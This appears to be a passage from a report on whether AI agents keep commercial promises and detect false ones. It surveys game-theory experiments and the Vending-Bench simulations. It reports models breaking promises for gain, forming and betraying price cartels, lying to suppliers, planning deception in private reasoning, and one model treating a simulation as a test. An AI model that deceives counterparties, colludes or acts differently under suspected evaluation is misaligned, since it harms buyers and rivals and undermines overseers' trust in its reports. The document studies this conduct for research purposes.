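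Many of these departures would have bothered nobody. In one game, three fishermen share a lake, and each takes up to five fish. If they take more than nine in total, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. Suppose the model has "announced" two fish and the others have announced four each. If it keeps to its announcement, the total is ten and everyone loses. If it takes one fish instead, it saves the lake, but that counts as a lie in the experiment.

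Shi and colleagues therefore sorted the departures by who gained from them, assuming the others did what they had announced. The table shows how often the models made each kind of departure when a game allowed it.

| Kind of departure | How often models made it |
|---|---|
| Win-win: the model gains and the group is no worse off | 73% |
| Selfish: the model gains at the group's expense | 38% |
| Altruistic: the group gains but the model doesn't | 28% |
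| Sabotaging: neither gains | 19% |

Only the selfish departures resemble a supplier keeping the buyer's money, and the models differed widely in how often they made them. In a game called Public Goods, each player starts with five tokens and decides how many to put in a pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally among the players. In a group of five, a player gets back only 0.3 of each token it puts in, so it always earns more by giving nothing. GPT-5 gave less than it had announced in 83% of scenarios. In the other 17%, it had been assigned an announcement of zero, so it broke every promise it could profit from breaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a little over half of such promises, and Qwen3-30B broke none.

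This is weak evidence about sincere promises. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that abandons an assigned announcement would probably abandon its own too. But a model that avoids false promises might have announced zero tokens if the experiment had let it choose. The prompt also told the models to maximise their payout, so the results may show obedience as much as dishonesty. They still matter to a buyer, because a supplier might well give its agent the same instruction.

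The models often seemed to overlook the announcement. GPT-5-nano, for example, took five fish after "announcing" one and explained only that the lake could sustain that. In about 54% of the 20,428 cases where a model departed from its announcement, its written reasoning didn't acknowledge doing so. Shi and colleagues say this was the usual pattern for most models, but by their own counts it describes more than half of the departures for only four of the nine. The share was 89% for GPT-5-nano and 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reminder before the deadline may help an agent that has overlooked its promise, but it is less likely to help one that reasons, as Claude did in one scenario, that the rules contain "no enforcement mechanism".

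### Announcements that the models made themselves

Three months later, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the models choose what to announce. Groups of five agents, all running on the same model (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick), played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, read the announcements of the agents before it, made its own public announcement, and then privately chose its move. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others. Each model played each game 20 times.

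The table shows the share of announcements the agents broke. The second column describes when a player would gain by breaking a cooperative promise.

| Cooperative promise | When breaking it pays | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: order the cheap dish when the group splits the bill | Always | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Public Goods: put tokens in the pot | Always | 26% | 20% | 88% |
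| Tragedy of the Commons: take a fair share of the fish | If the others leave fish to spare | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: give up a small gain to spare everyone a large loss | If someone else volunteers | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| El Farol Bar: stay away from a bar that is fun only when under half full | If at most one other player goes | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Weakest Link: work as hard as possible | If someone else slacks | 15% | 0% | 25% |

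According to cheap-talk theory, promises should be most credible in Weakest Link, where each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. If the others believe a promise of full effort and act on it, the speaker does best to keep it. A speaker that plans to slack gains nothing by being believed, because its own low effort limits what everyone earns. Claude kept all 1,000 of its promises and earned the maximum of 5 points a round. The other two models broke promises that they had little reason to break. GPT's rate of broken promises fell from 57% in the first round to 11% in the last, and Llama's fell from 72% to 10%. The GPT agents averaged only 0.62 points, so they seem to have settled on very little effort.

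In the Diner's Dilemma, the theory predicts that promises will be worthless, because a player always gains by ordering the expensive dish. It brings 5 more points of enjoyment and adds 1.2 points to the player's share of the bill, a net gain of 3.8. As predicted, GPT agents announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. They earned 2 points each, but would have earned 3 if everyone had ordered the cheap dish.

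Claude's agents also earned 2 points, which means they nearly always ordered the expensive dish. They broke fewer promises than GPT's agents only because they stopped making them. In the first round all of them broke their announcements, but in the second only 6% did. They became more honest without becoming more cooperative. Their honesty still helps a buyer, who loses no money to a supplier that admits it won't ship.

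Llama's agents did the reverse, announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They earned almost 3 points each, the best result the group could achieve together. They broke 98% of their announcements and harmed nobody, like a supplier that turns down an order and ships it anyway. A high breach rate therefore shows that an agent's actions don't match its words, but not that others are harmed. The buyer needs to know what share of the suppliers that promise to ship actually do. In the Diner's Dilemma, the equivalent share for GPT was close to zero.

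In Public Goods, theory again predicts selfish moves. GPT's agents eventually settled into announcing that they would give nothing, and then gave nothing. Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round but only 8% in the last. Their average earnings rose from 5 points to about 6.1, which means that each agent was by then giving about two of its five tokens on average. This is the experiment's best evidence that agents can learn to keep promises even when breaking them would earn more in that round. But these agents played with the same partners repeatedly, so they also had future cooperation to protect, like the supplier in the repeated prepayment deal.

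The theory's tests can mislead when many agents make the same promise, as in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In this game, everyone loses 5 points if nobody volunteers. If somebody does, the volunteer gets nothing and the others get 1 point each. A single promise to volunteer should be credible. If the others rely on it and hold back, the speaker must volunteer or lose 5 points. A speaker that planned to hold back would not want to make the promise, because it would give the others less reason to volunteer. Yet in the first round, 98% of Llama's agents announced that they would volunteer and none of them did, so they all lost 5 points. Each may have relied on the others' promises. A buyer that needs something done should therefore get the promise from one named agent, not from a whole group.

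The theory predicts what agents do better than it predicts whether their actions will match their announcements. In both the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, a player always gains by breaking a promise, but breach rates ranged from 20% to 98%, depending largely on what the models announced.

### Planned lies and changes of mind

The private plans help to separate insincere promises from later changes of mind, and they show that the same model can do both, depending on the situation. When GPT broke its word in the Diner's Dilemma, its plan had nearly always described the breach in advance. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% of its breaches matched such a plan, and the rest usually came after it had read what the others announced.

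The planning prompt may have encouraged the lies, because it had the agent state separately what it would do and what it would say. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision. A buyer won't see the supplier's private plan, but it can give the supplier less chance to change its mind by leaving little time between the promise and the shipment.

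When agents built on different models played together, some earned far more than others. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma earned 0.82 points a round, compared with their 2.37. Among four Claude agents it earned 0.02, compared with their 2.62. When the others said they would order the cheap dish, the Llama agent tended to order it, while the others ordered the expensive one. Letting it speak last, after hearing everyone else, made its losses worse, and the gap lasted through all ten rounds.

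Shi and colleagues infer that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk, but this may be too simple. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents finished 2.85 points ahead. The gaps were also much smaller in games such as Weakest Link, where an agent can't profit from a partner's trust in the same way. An agent's record with copies of itself therefore seems to be a poor guide to how it will treat agents built on other models.

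### What the principal tells its agent

The supplier writes its agent's instructions, and a sentence or two in them can change how the agent behaves. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had agents built on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, play 30 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma and exchange messages. In 10% of cases, the program reversed an agent's move, so a partner couldn't be sure whether a betrayal was deliberate.

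Agents with no special instructions broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate. Agents told that they were self-interested and could consider how to mislead or deceive their opponent broke 84%. This second group promised cooperation in 75% of the rounds in which they cooperated (*k*) and in 89% of the rounds in which they didn't (*b*), so a promise from one of them was slight evidence that it would not cooperate. If these breach rates applied to the prepayment example, the buyer would at least break even as long as no more than about 26% of promises came from agents told they could consider deception.

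The 1.1% figure is less reassuring than it looks because keeping promises was in the agents' interest. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round after each one, and with these payoffs a 50% chance is enough to make cooperation worthwhile against a partner that would stop cooperating after a betrayal. The agents also chose their move before writing their message, so some of their promises described a decision they had already made.

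Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that deceptive agents did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because their partners stopped cooperating. They did very well in a game where four agents share a supply of apples, which runs out unless enough of them spend time cleaning. One deceptive agent playing with three ordinary ones earned 7.9 apples a round, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary agents. Without messages, the figures were 3.9 and 2.0. The deceptive agent could promise to clean and then harvest instead, and the others couldn't exclude it without letting the apples run out for everyone. A buyer is in a better position, because it can stop ordering from a supplier that cheats.

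A program that read the deceptive agents' written reasoning did no better than chance at telling which promises they meant to keep, while one that read the model's internal activity perfectly separated those promises from the rest. But only 25 of the 1,261 promises in that comparison were sincere, and a supplier is unlikely to let a buyer look inside its model. A platform that runs the agents itself might be able to check promises this way.

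Someone other than the principal may also talk an agent out of a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in a simulated workplace chat. Larger models, and models that reason before they answer, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to, although only the promisee has the right to release them. Smaller models kept promises even after the promisee had released them. Nearly all the models took up a released promise again when a bystander told them to. Telling the models who may release a promise corrected the excessive deference. A supplier's agent should have that rule in its instructions, along with a list of its promises and who they were made to. Otherwise a colleague in the same chat could cancel the buyer's order without the buyer's knowledge.

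### When both sides want the promise kept

The most impressive results for promises come from the Stag Hunt. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) reports that in earlier work on a four-player version, letting each agent broadcast a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. An agent earns 10 points if all four hunt stag and nothing if it hunts stag and anyone else doesn't, while hunting hare always earns 3. Hunting stag is therefore the better choice even if an agent is only just over 30% sure that all the others will do the same.

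This case is easier than Aumann's because the hare hunter earns the same whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by misleading them. Farrell and Rabin would expect the jump to 96.7%, but it is weak evidence about a supplier that profits from its buyer's mistaken trust.

In June 2026, El Mir and colleagues tested how agents in a four-agent stag hunt respond when one of them announces one action and takes another. They used older models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When all four agents were free to choose, they all hunted stag in 77% of rounds. The researchers then programmed one agent to always broadcast "stag" but hunt hare, which made a successful stag hunt impossible. In the first round, 98% of the other agents' choices were still stag. This fell to 43% in the second round and 38% in the fifth.

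After the betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek usually gave up on the stag for good, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept trying and earned 0.45 points a round, compared with 2.42 for those that gave up. Because the liar was programmed, the experiment doesn't measure how often models break their own promises.

El Mir and colleagues also found that telling agents more about the communication channel could make them less likely to cooperate. When the researchers told agents in the prompt that they could see messages only from their two neighbours, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When the researchers applied the same limit without mentioning it, and also left out the number of players, all four did so in every round. A promise seems less effective at getting a group to cooperate if its members know that some of them haven't heard it.

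Messages can also make agents easier to predict. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had small models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma presented in several ways, such as a business deal. For most combinations of model and presentation, exchanging one-sentence messages made the average cooperation rate change more smoothly from round to round. But two agents that betray each other in every round would count as perfectly stable by this measure, so these results don't show whether agents kept their word.

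### Promises an agent has no means to keep

An agent can also fail to keep a promise without gaining anything by it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied promises that an agent's software cannot carry out. For example, a chatbot that writes "I will remind you tomorrow" may not run again until the user sends another message. The study tested four small open models on 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions. With no tools and no information about their limits, the models made an empty promise in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have done something they hadn't in 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%.

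GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies, usually because it declined or told users how to get what they wanted themselves. It also judged all the replies, including its own, which may have made its failure rate look too low. It judged the small models somewhat harshly, but Tang and colleagues estimate that the small models' failure rate would be at least 31.5% even if every doubtful case were resolved in their favour.

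When the small models had a scheduling tool, their failure rate dropped to 14.8%, but they sometimes promised a reminder without using the tool to set it. Excluding replies that were waiting for more information, this happened with 7.6% of the promises that required the tool, compared with about 1% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A supplier's agent could make the same mistake by promising to ship tomorrow without entering the order in the warehouse system. The buyer should therefore ask for an order number, preferably sent directly by the warehouse system. The agent's claim that it entered the order isn't enough, because in about one reply in ten, small models with a memory tool claimed to have saved something they hadn't.

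Suppliers can reduce such mistakes, though each method has a cost or a gap:

| Change to the agent | Failures with no tools | Side effect with a scheduling tool |
|---|---|---|
| State plainly what it can and can't do after replying | Down 21 points | Failures unchanged |
| Add strict rules about promises and tools | Down 41 points | Refuses 9 points more of the requests it could meet |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | Down 43 points | Refuses 1 point more |

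None of these changes reliably makes the agent use the tool it has. For example, rewriting a reply can remove the promise of a reminder, but the user still doesn't get the reminder.

### What would settle the question

A newer test, *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), is closer to the prepayment example than any of the games. Agents playing customers and suppliers negotiated contracts for catering, hotel cleaning and AI hosting, and then chose whether to perform. They earned well by frequently breaking contracts with cooperating partners. They kept doing so even when the chance that the terms could be met rose from 55% to 95%, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 55.6% of the suppliers'. If the supplier in the running example accepts a $20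 deposit and waits for the other $80, it risks this kind of deliberate breach by the customer.

On this evidence, a buyer shouldn't prepay $100 merely because an unknown agent has promised to ship. But the evidence dates quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic have already replaced GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and even GPT-6.1 Sol with newer models, which might keep their promises more often or lie more skilfully. Most of the experiments also had models play for points in what the prompts called games. Vending-Bench, covered in the next section, has models run simulated businesses, but no real customer loses money there either.

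A better test would give a supplier's agent real goods and a real buyer. The agent would write its own answer to a request for prepayment, and could refuse or say it was unsure. After the buyer paid, the agent could either ship the goods or keep the money. Project Deal came close to this, but its agents left the exchanges to humans, who were colleagues. A test among strangers would need a fund to compensate buyers who paid and received nothing.

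The researchers would also need a fair way to recognise a promise in ordinary language. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) offers one for negotiations. It counts a breach when an agent says something specific enough for its partner to rely on, such as "I'm likely staying away from gold", and then does otherwise without warning. Exempting agents that openly change their minds beforehand suits a buyer, which can keep its money if the warning comes before it pays.

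The test should record what every agent promised and did, including those that refused to promise, because the buyer needs both *k* and *b*. It should also vary the principal's instructions. If an agent's true rate of keeping promises were 85%, about 150 different deals would usually be enough to show that it exceeded the buyer's 77% threshold. Repeating one deal many times would add little, because in the April experiment Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 93% of scenarios.

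Above all, the researchers should vary how much the supplier gains by not shipping, perhaps from $4 to $80 to $1,000, with no later business at stake. If agents keep their promises about equally often at each amount, then promising itself influences what they do, and a buyer can rely on their promises for large orders. If they ship at $4 but keep the money at $1,000, the game theorists are right about the largest orders, which matter most.

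## Do AI agents believe promises they should doubt?

In tests, some buyer agents have sent large sums to suppliers that were cheating them, and at least one was so suspicious that it probably lost good business. Broken promises would matter much less if buyer agents could reliably tell which suppliers were lying, because a false promise harms a buyer only if the buyer acts on it.

Much of the evidence comes from *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year, finding suppliers online and ordering by email. Its score is the money in its account at the end. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to change the terms after attracting an order, and even honest ones may deliver late or go out of business. The model has to work out which ones to avoid. In a competitive version,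 Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

### A price floor of $2.15

In July 2026, Andon Labs put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in the Arena together. The models knew their rivals were AI systems, but each used a human name, so they didn't know which ones. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes what they did.

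All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it because it considered undercutting to be competition, not fraud. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulation's "management" and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus. Management never intervened and answered every complaint with the same message, quoted in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026): "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon."

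The promise was worth little, as an example with invented sales figures shows. Suppose 30 people a day each buy a bottle of water from the cheapest machine, splitting equally if prices match. Under the truce, each seller makes 65 cents on each of 10 bottles, or $6.50 a day. If Sol charges $2.14, it sells all 30 and makes $19.20 that day. If the others match its price the next day, each seller then makes $6.40 a day. Sol gains $12.70 on the first day and loses 10 cents a day afterwards, so the losses would take 127 days to cancel out the gain. Only a real price war would have made breaking the promise expensive, and Opus should have asked whether anyone would start one.

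Opus's mistake also cost it little, because it could change its own price as soon as it noticed the missing sales, while a buyer that has prepaid can't limit its loss this way.

Kimi may have suffered for longer. It made a pricing deal with Opus that Sol refused to join. Sol undercut them both, and Opus quickly lowered its prices but waited a week to tell Kimi that it had broken their agreement. In another email, with a subject line about stopping the penny war, Opus told Sol that it now accepted fixed prices, but its private reasoning shows that it planned to undercut Sol on the most profitable goods. This time Sol refused and reported Opus to management.

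### What the broken truces show

Across all the July games, Opus broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi one. These are counts rather than rates, and a model that proposes many truces, as Opus did, has more to break. The counts leave out how many truces each model kept, which a rival would need to know before believing its next one.

Breaking these promises also helped the customers. They paid a cent less for water when Sol broke the first truce, and a full price war could have saved them up to 65 cents a bottle. Nobody should want agents to keep agreements that would be illegal in a real market. The breaches are evidence that an agent's word to a rival is unreliable, but not that the agent will cheat its customers. Sol betrayed its partners within hours of making a deal, yet it paid customers $655 in refunds over six games, compared with $8.54 from Opus.

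The most frequent truce-breaker didn't win either. In the Arena, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Some press reports, including TechRepublic's, give $11,182 as Opus's result against its rivals, but that was its average when it played alone.

The models knew that they were in a simulation, which may have made them more willing to cheat. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, accepts this but doubts that a model can reliably tell a simulation from real life. The prompts also give the models a reason to cheat. Under the single-player instructions, only the model's bank balance counts. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's tests of Claude, describes an Arena prompt for an earlier model that threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown.

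Agents don't always betray one another's trust in these simulations. In an earlier round, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed to a rival's proposal, raised its main drink prices by about 34% and later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed every direct channel, so they could no longer exchange promises, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

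### The models that came next

Conduct in the Arena varies widely between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol didn't collude either, but it sold stock it had promised to pull and kept goods it hadn't been charged for. It won three of the four Arena games against Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7.

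All three models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked its existing supplier for but not gotten. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price.

Here the supplier was too trusting. Any buyer gains if a supplier thinks the buyer has a cheaper offer, so the claim alone was no evidence that the offer existed, and believing it cost the supplier up to 35 cents a can. The supplier could have asked for a recent invoice, or quoted the lowest price it was content to accept and let the buyer leave if it refused.

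### Money sent to fraudulent suppliers

The clearest evidence of gullibility comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers roughly thirty times as much money as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership", which is more than four fifths of the roughly $10,900 that Opus 4.7 had at the end of an average year.

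Opus 4.8 also negotiated poorly, agreeing to pay suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did. The two failings are related but call for different remedies. An agent can avoid a bad price by comparing quotes before it pays, but this may not expose a supplier that will never ship, because that supplier may offer an excellent price.

In late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made a mistake closer to the prepayment example. It paid a supplier before they had agreed on the order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. The loss didn't require anyone to lie. The agent could have prevented it by asking for a written order confirmation before paying, since a defunct firm would have struggled to send one.

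Agents can lose money in simpler bargaining too. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate consumer purchases for simulated buyers and sellers. Some buyer agents agreed to pay more than their users' budgets allowed, and stronger models generally got better deals. Those losses show poor bargaining or a failure to follow instructions, and are weak evidence of whether an agent can recognise a false promise. A firm can prevent most such losses with a spending limit that the agent cannot change.

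In Project Deal, Anthropic's office market, the employees exchanged the goods themselves, so an agent that believed everything would have done as well as one that could recognize a dishonest trader. The project therefore couldn't have revealed either GPT-5.1's mistake or Opus 4.8's.

### An agent that suspected everyone

Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, had the opposite problem. It recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test and had read the paper describing it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Andon Labs post. When a supplier went out of business, Fable thought it was a trap. It also treated customer complaints as test questions and suspected the firms it traded with were fake.

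It was partly right, because the simulation does contain dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies. But its orders were all too small to qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. It finished the year with $9,628, in twelfth place. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon made $16,484 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made $15,515.

Andon Labs says that excessive caution explains only part of this gap, and that Fable also bargained weakly and had trouble with its memory. Fable still earned far more than Claude Fable 5.1, which averaged $5,422.

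Small first orders are sensible with a new supplier, as the section on records explained, but they become expensive if the agent never increases them after the supplier has delivered. A firm should ask why its agent is still buying 20 cans at a time from a supplier that has delivered every week since March.

### Finding the liar among several sources

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment that measures credulity more directly. A listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't see. Four scripted "scouts" each report on part of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody tells the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

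The scouts' reports overlap, so the listener can work out who is lying. If one scout says the northern road is fast and another says it is slow, either could be wrong. If a third also says it is slow, the listener should suspect the first. An attentive listener would remember this and give less weight to that scout's later reports, including those no one else can confirm.

Anthropic compared each model with two simple policies. One always averages all the reports, and the other ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, stayed near 85% accuracy, while the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%.

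This is encouraging for buyers, but judging the scouts' reports is easier than judging a promise, because the scouts describe facts that are already true or false, and other scouts can see some of the same facts. A buyer with one supplier and one promise has nobody to compare it with. The buyer can partly check the promise by asking the courier whether a collection is booked, or by asking other customers whether their orders arrived. These sources have to be independent of the supplier, since a dishonest supplier can also invent satisfied customers.

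Anthropic also tested whether agents can be too slow to believe each other. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts favouring the better one were scattered among individual members. To choose correctly, agents had to share what only they knew, and the others had to believe them over the apparent consensus. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups built on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

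A firm could easily have the same problem. Suppose its purchasing, finance and compliance agents have all seen a supplier's excellent ratings, but only the logistics agent knows that the supplier's warehouse closed last week. If the others stick to the majority view, the firm will prepay $100 to a supplier that can't ship.

A general instruction to be more sceptical would help with the lying scout but make the group less willing to listen to the logistics agent. Anthropic says of both experiments that changing agents' overall level of trust fixes one mistake but worsens the other. An agent needs to adjust its trust to the source, the subject and what the source gains from being believed. The lying scout had contradicted other witnesses, while the logistics agent worked for the same firm and had nothing to gain by inventing a closed warehouse.

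### Are honest agents easier to fool?

Opus 4.8 lost far more to fraud than Opus 4.7, and it was also much more honest. Andon Labs saw none of the invented quotes or false refund promises that it had reported for other recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, although less often than earlier models did. Training may have made the model both more truthful and more trusting, because rewarding agreeable behaviour could discourage an agent from lying and also from challenging other people's claims.

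A comparison across more models gives this idea little support. The balances below are averages for models playing alone.

| Model | Deception that Andon Labs reported | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | None | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Lied to suppliers | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented competitors' quotes | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments | $10,537 |
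| Claude Opus 5.5 | Invented quotes and a price history | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | $7,524 |

GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned more than every model in the table that did. It could hardly have earned so much if suppliers had regularly fooled it. Lying didn't guarantee success. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that invented a competing quote and was the only one to start price-fixing in its Arena games, yet finished behind both GPT-5.5 and the trusting Opus 4.8.

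Final balances are an imperfect measure of gullibility because they also depend on bargaining, pricing and keeping the machine stocked. Opus 4.8, for example, often left its machine nearly empty. But experiments by Shi and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their Llama agents were easy to exploit in the Diner's Dilemma, even though they failed to follow through on nearly all of their own announcements.

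Honesty seems to be a separate skill from not believing lies, and a developer can train an agent for both. A firm worried about fraud therefore has no good reason to choose a dishonest agent. It should test how the agent handles dishonest suppliers, however honest the agent itself is.

### Whether instructions, memory or stronger models help

Every model that Anthropic tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own interests, but the models didn't tend to act on this knowledge without a prompt. A reminder might therefore help, though the scout experiment didn't measure how much, since it deliberately included no warning. A vague reminder might also make models too suspicious. Fable 5.2 already knew that its world contained cheats, and it responded by suspecting nearly everybody.

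A narrower instruction is likely to work better, because the agent can follow it without recognising a lie. An agent told never to send more than $100 to a supplier that has yet to deliver anything could not have paid a new one $9,000 for a membership, however convincing the sales pitch. Having the payment system apply the limit would be safer still, because a supplier that can talk an agent into buying a membership can perhaps talk it into making an exception.

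Memory may explain part of Opus 4.8's trouble. Andon Labs ran the model again with less reasoning before each action, and it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At the higher setting, it used about five times as much text for reasoning, so it filled its working memory faster and had to replace the details with a summary more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model forgot things it needed to know. An agent that has forgotten a supplier's missing delivery from last month can't consider it when judging that supplier's next promise.

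Notes don't automatically solve this. Opus 4.8 could keep notes, but it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times in a run while accumulating a dozen overlapping ones. A buyer agent would be better off with a fixed table of each supplier's name, what the supplier promised, what the buyer paid and what arrived. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave its shop agent a system of this kind for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. Anthropic thought poor tools had probably caused many of the agent's earlier difficulties. A table can't help with a supplier the buyer has never used, which is when the buyer most needs to know whom to believe.

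Stronger models do better on average at finding the lying scout and at running the vending machine. But a newer version can be worse than the one it replaces, as Opus 4.8 was, so a firm should run its own fraud tests before switching its purchasing agent to a new model, even if the new model scores higher on everything else.

Another risk arises when many buyer agents use the same model, because a fraudulent message that fools one may fool most of the others, whereas it may fool only one human buyer in a hundred. Anthropic found that copies of a model in similar situations tend to make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. A thief can also test messages privately on a copy of the model until it finds wording that works. Firms could limit the damage by having a different model review large prepayments, although both models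 may still be fooled by some of the same messages.

### A test that counts both mistakes

Vending-Bench reports an agent's final balance, which depends on many things besides gullibility. Counting only the money lost to cheats would be worse in one respect, because an agent could get a perfect score by never buying anything.

A better test would give a buyer agent offers from many suppliers, after the experimenters had set each supplier's chance of shipping. Suppose the agent receives 100 offers like the one in the prepayment example, all promising to ship tomorrow. Half come from suppliers that ship 90% of the time, so prepaying them earns $17 per offer on average. The other half come from suppliers that ship 60% of the time, so prepaying them loses $22 per offer on average.

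| Buyer agent | Lost on unreliable suppliers | Missed on reliable suppliers | Total result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every promise | $1,100 | $0 | −$250 |
| Believes none | $0 | $850 | $0 |
| Can tell the suppliers apart | $0 | $0 | +$850 |

If we count only the first kind of loss, the second and third agents look equally good. The total alone can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of suppliers. If more than 56% of them were reliable, an agent that believed everyone would lose less than one that believed no one, even though neither had become better at judging promises. Evaluators should therefore report both losses and repeat the trial with different mixes.

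The suppliers would need to leave some evidence that an attentive agent could find, such as a delivery record, a courier's answer or a contradiction between two emails. Otherwise, agents could only guess. The researchers could also vary the wording while keeping the evidence the same, to see whether a warmer or more detailed promise attracts more money. If each model also played the supplier, the researchers could check whether the models that make the fewest false promises also believe promises most often.

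Some of the trials should contain no cheats. Fable 5.2 had read about Vending-Bench and expected to find dishonest suppliers there. If the share of cheats could be anything from none to most, a model that recognised the test would still have to look at the evidence about each supplier to decide whom to trust.

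## Can a penalty reach the agent that broke its word?

Suppose a supplier's agent takes the buyer's $100 and ships nothing. The buyer leaves a bad review, and the next morning the same firm is selling under a new name. Bad reviews and lawsuits deter cheating only if the loss falls on whoever decided to cheat, or on someone who can prevent a repeat. A bond avoids part of the problem because the supplier hands over the money in advance, but most suppliers don't post one.

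### What a record is a record of

An agent's conduct depends on its language model, its deployment (the instructions, memory and tools it runs with) and its principal, who may not have the promised goods. A record under a single name mixes all three, and each can change while the name stays the same. The supplier can switch models overnight, sell the business, or add a sentence to the agent's instructions. One added sentence was enough to make the Gemma agents break most of their promises. The supplier can also change the agent's name and keep everything else.

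The model is a poor place to attach an agent's record. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release have the same model fingerprint, so the fingerprint identifies a group and not an individual. In the prepayment example, the best target for a penalty is the principal, which keeps the $100 and controls the warehouse.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the link between an agent's action and a human principal "thin" identity. They argue that the law will also need "thick" identity, a way to tell agents apart, because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews. On their account, a penalty deters a capable agent if it sets back that agent's own goals, but not if it falls on a different agent. They imagine a home assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents to speed up the internet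 connection. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents involved no longer exist.

For an unshipped order, thin identity probably accounts for most of the penalty's effect, because a firm that pays for its agent's broken promises has a reason to choose an agent that breaks fewer. Thick identity matters more if firms stop supervising their agents closely enough to notice broken promises.

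### When a new name costs nothing

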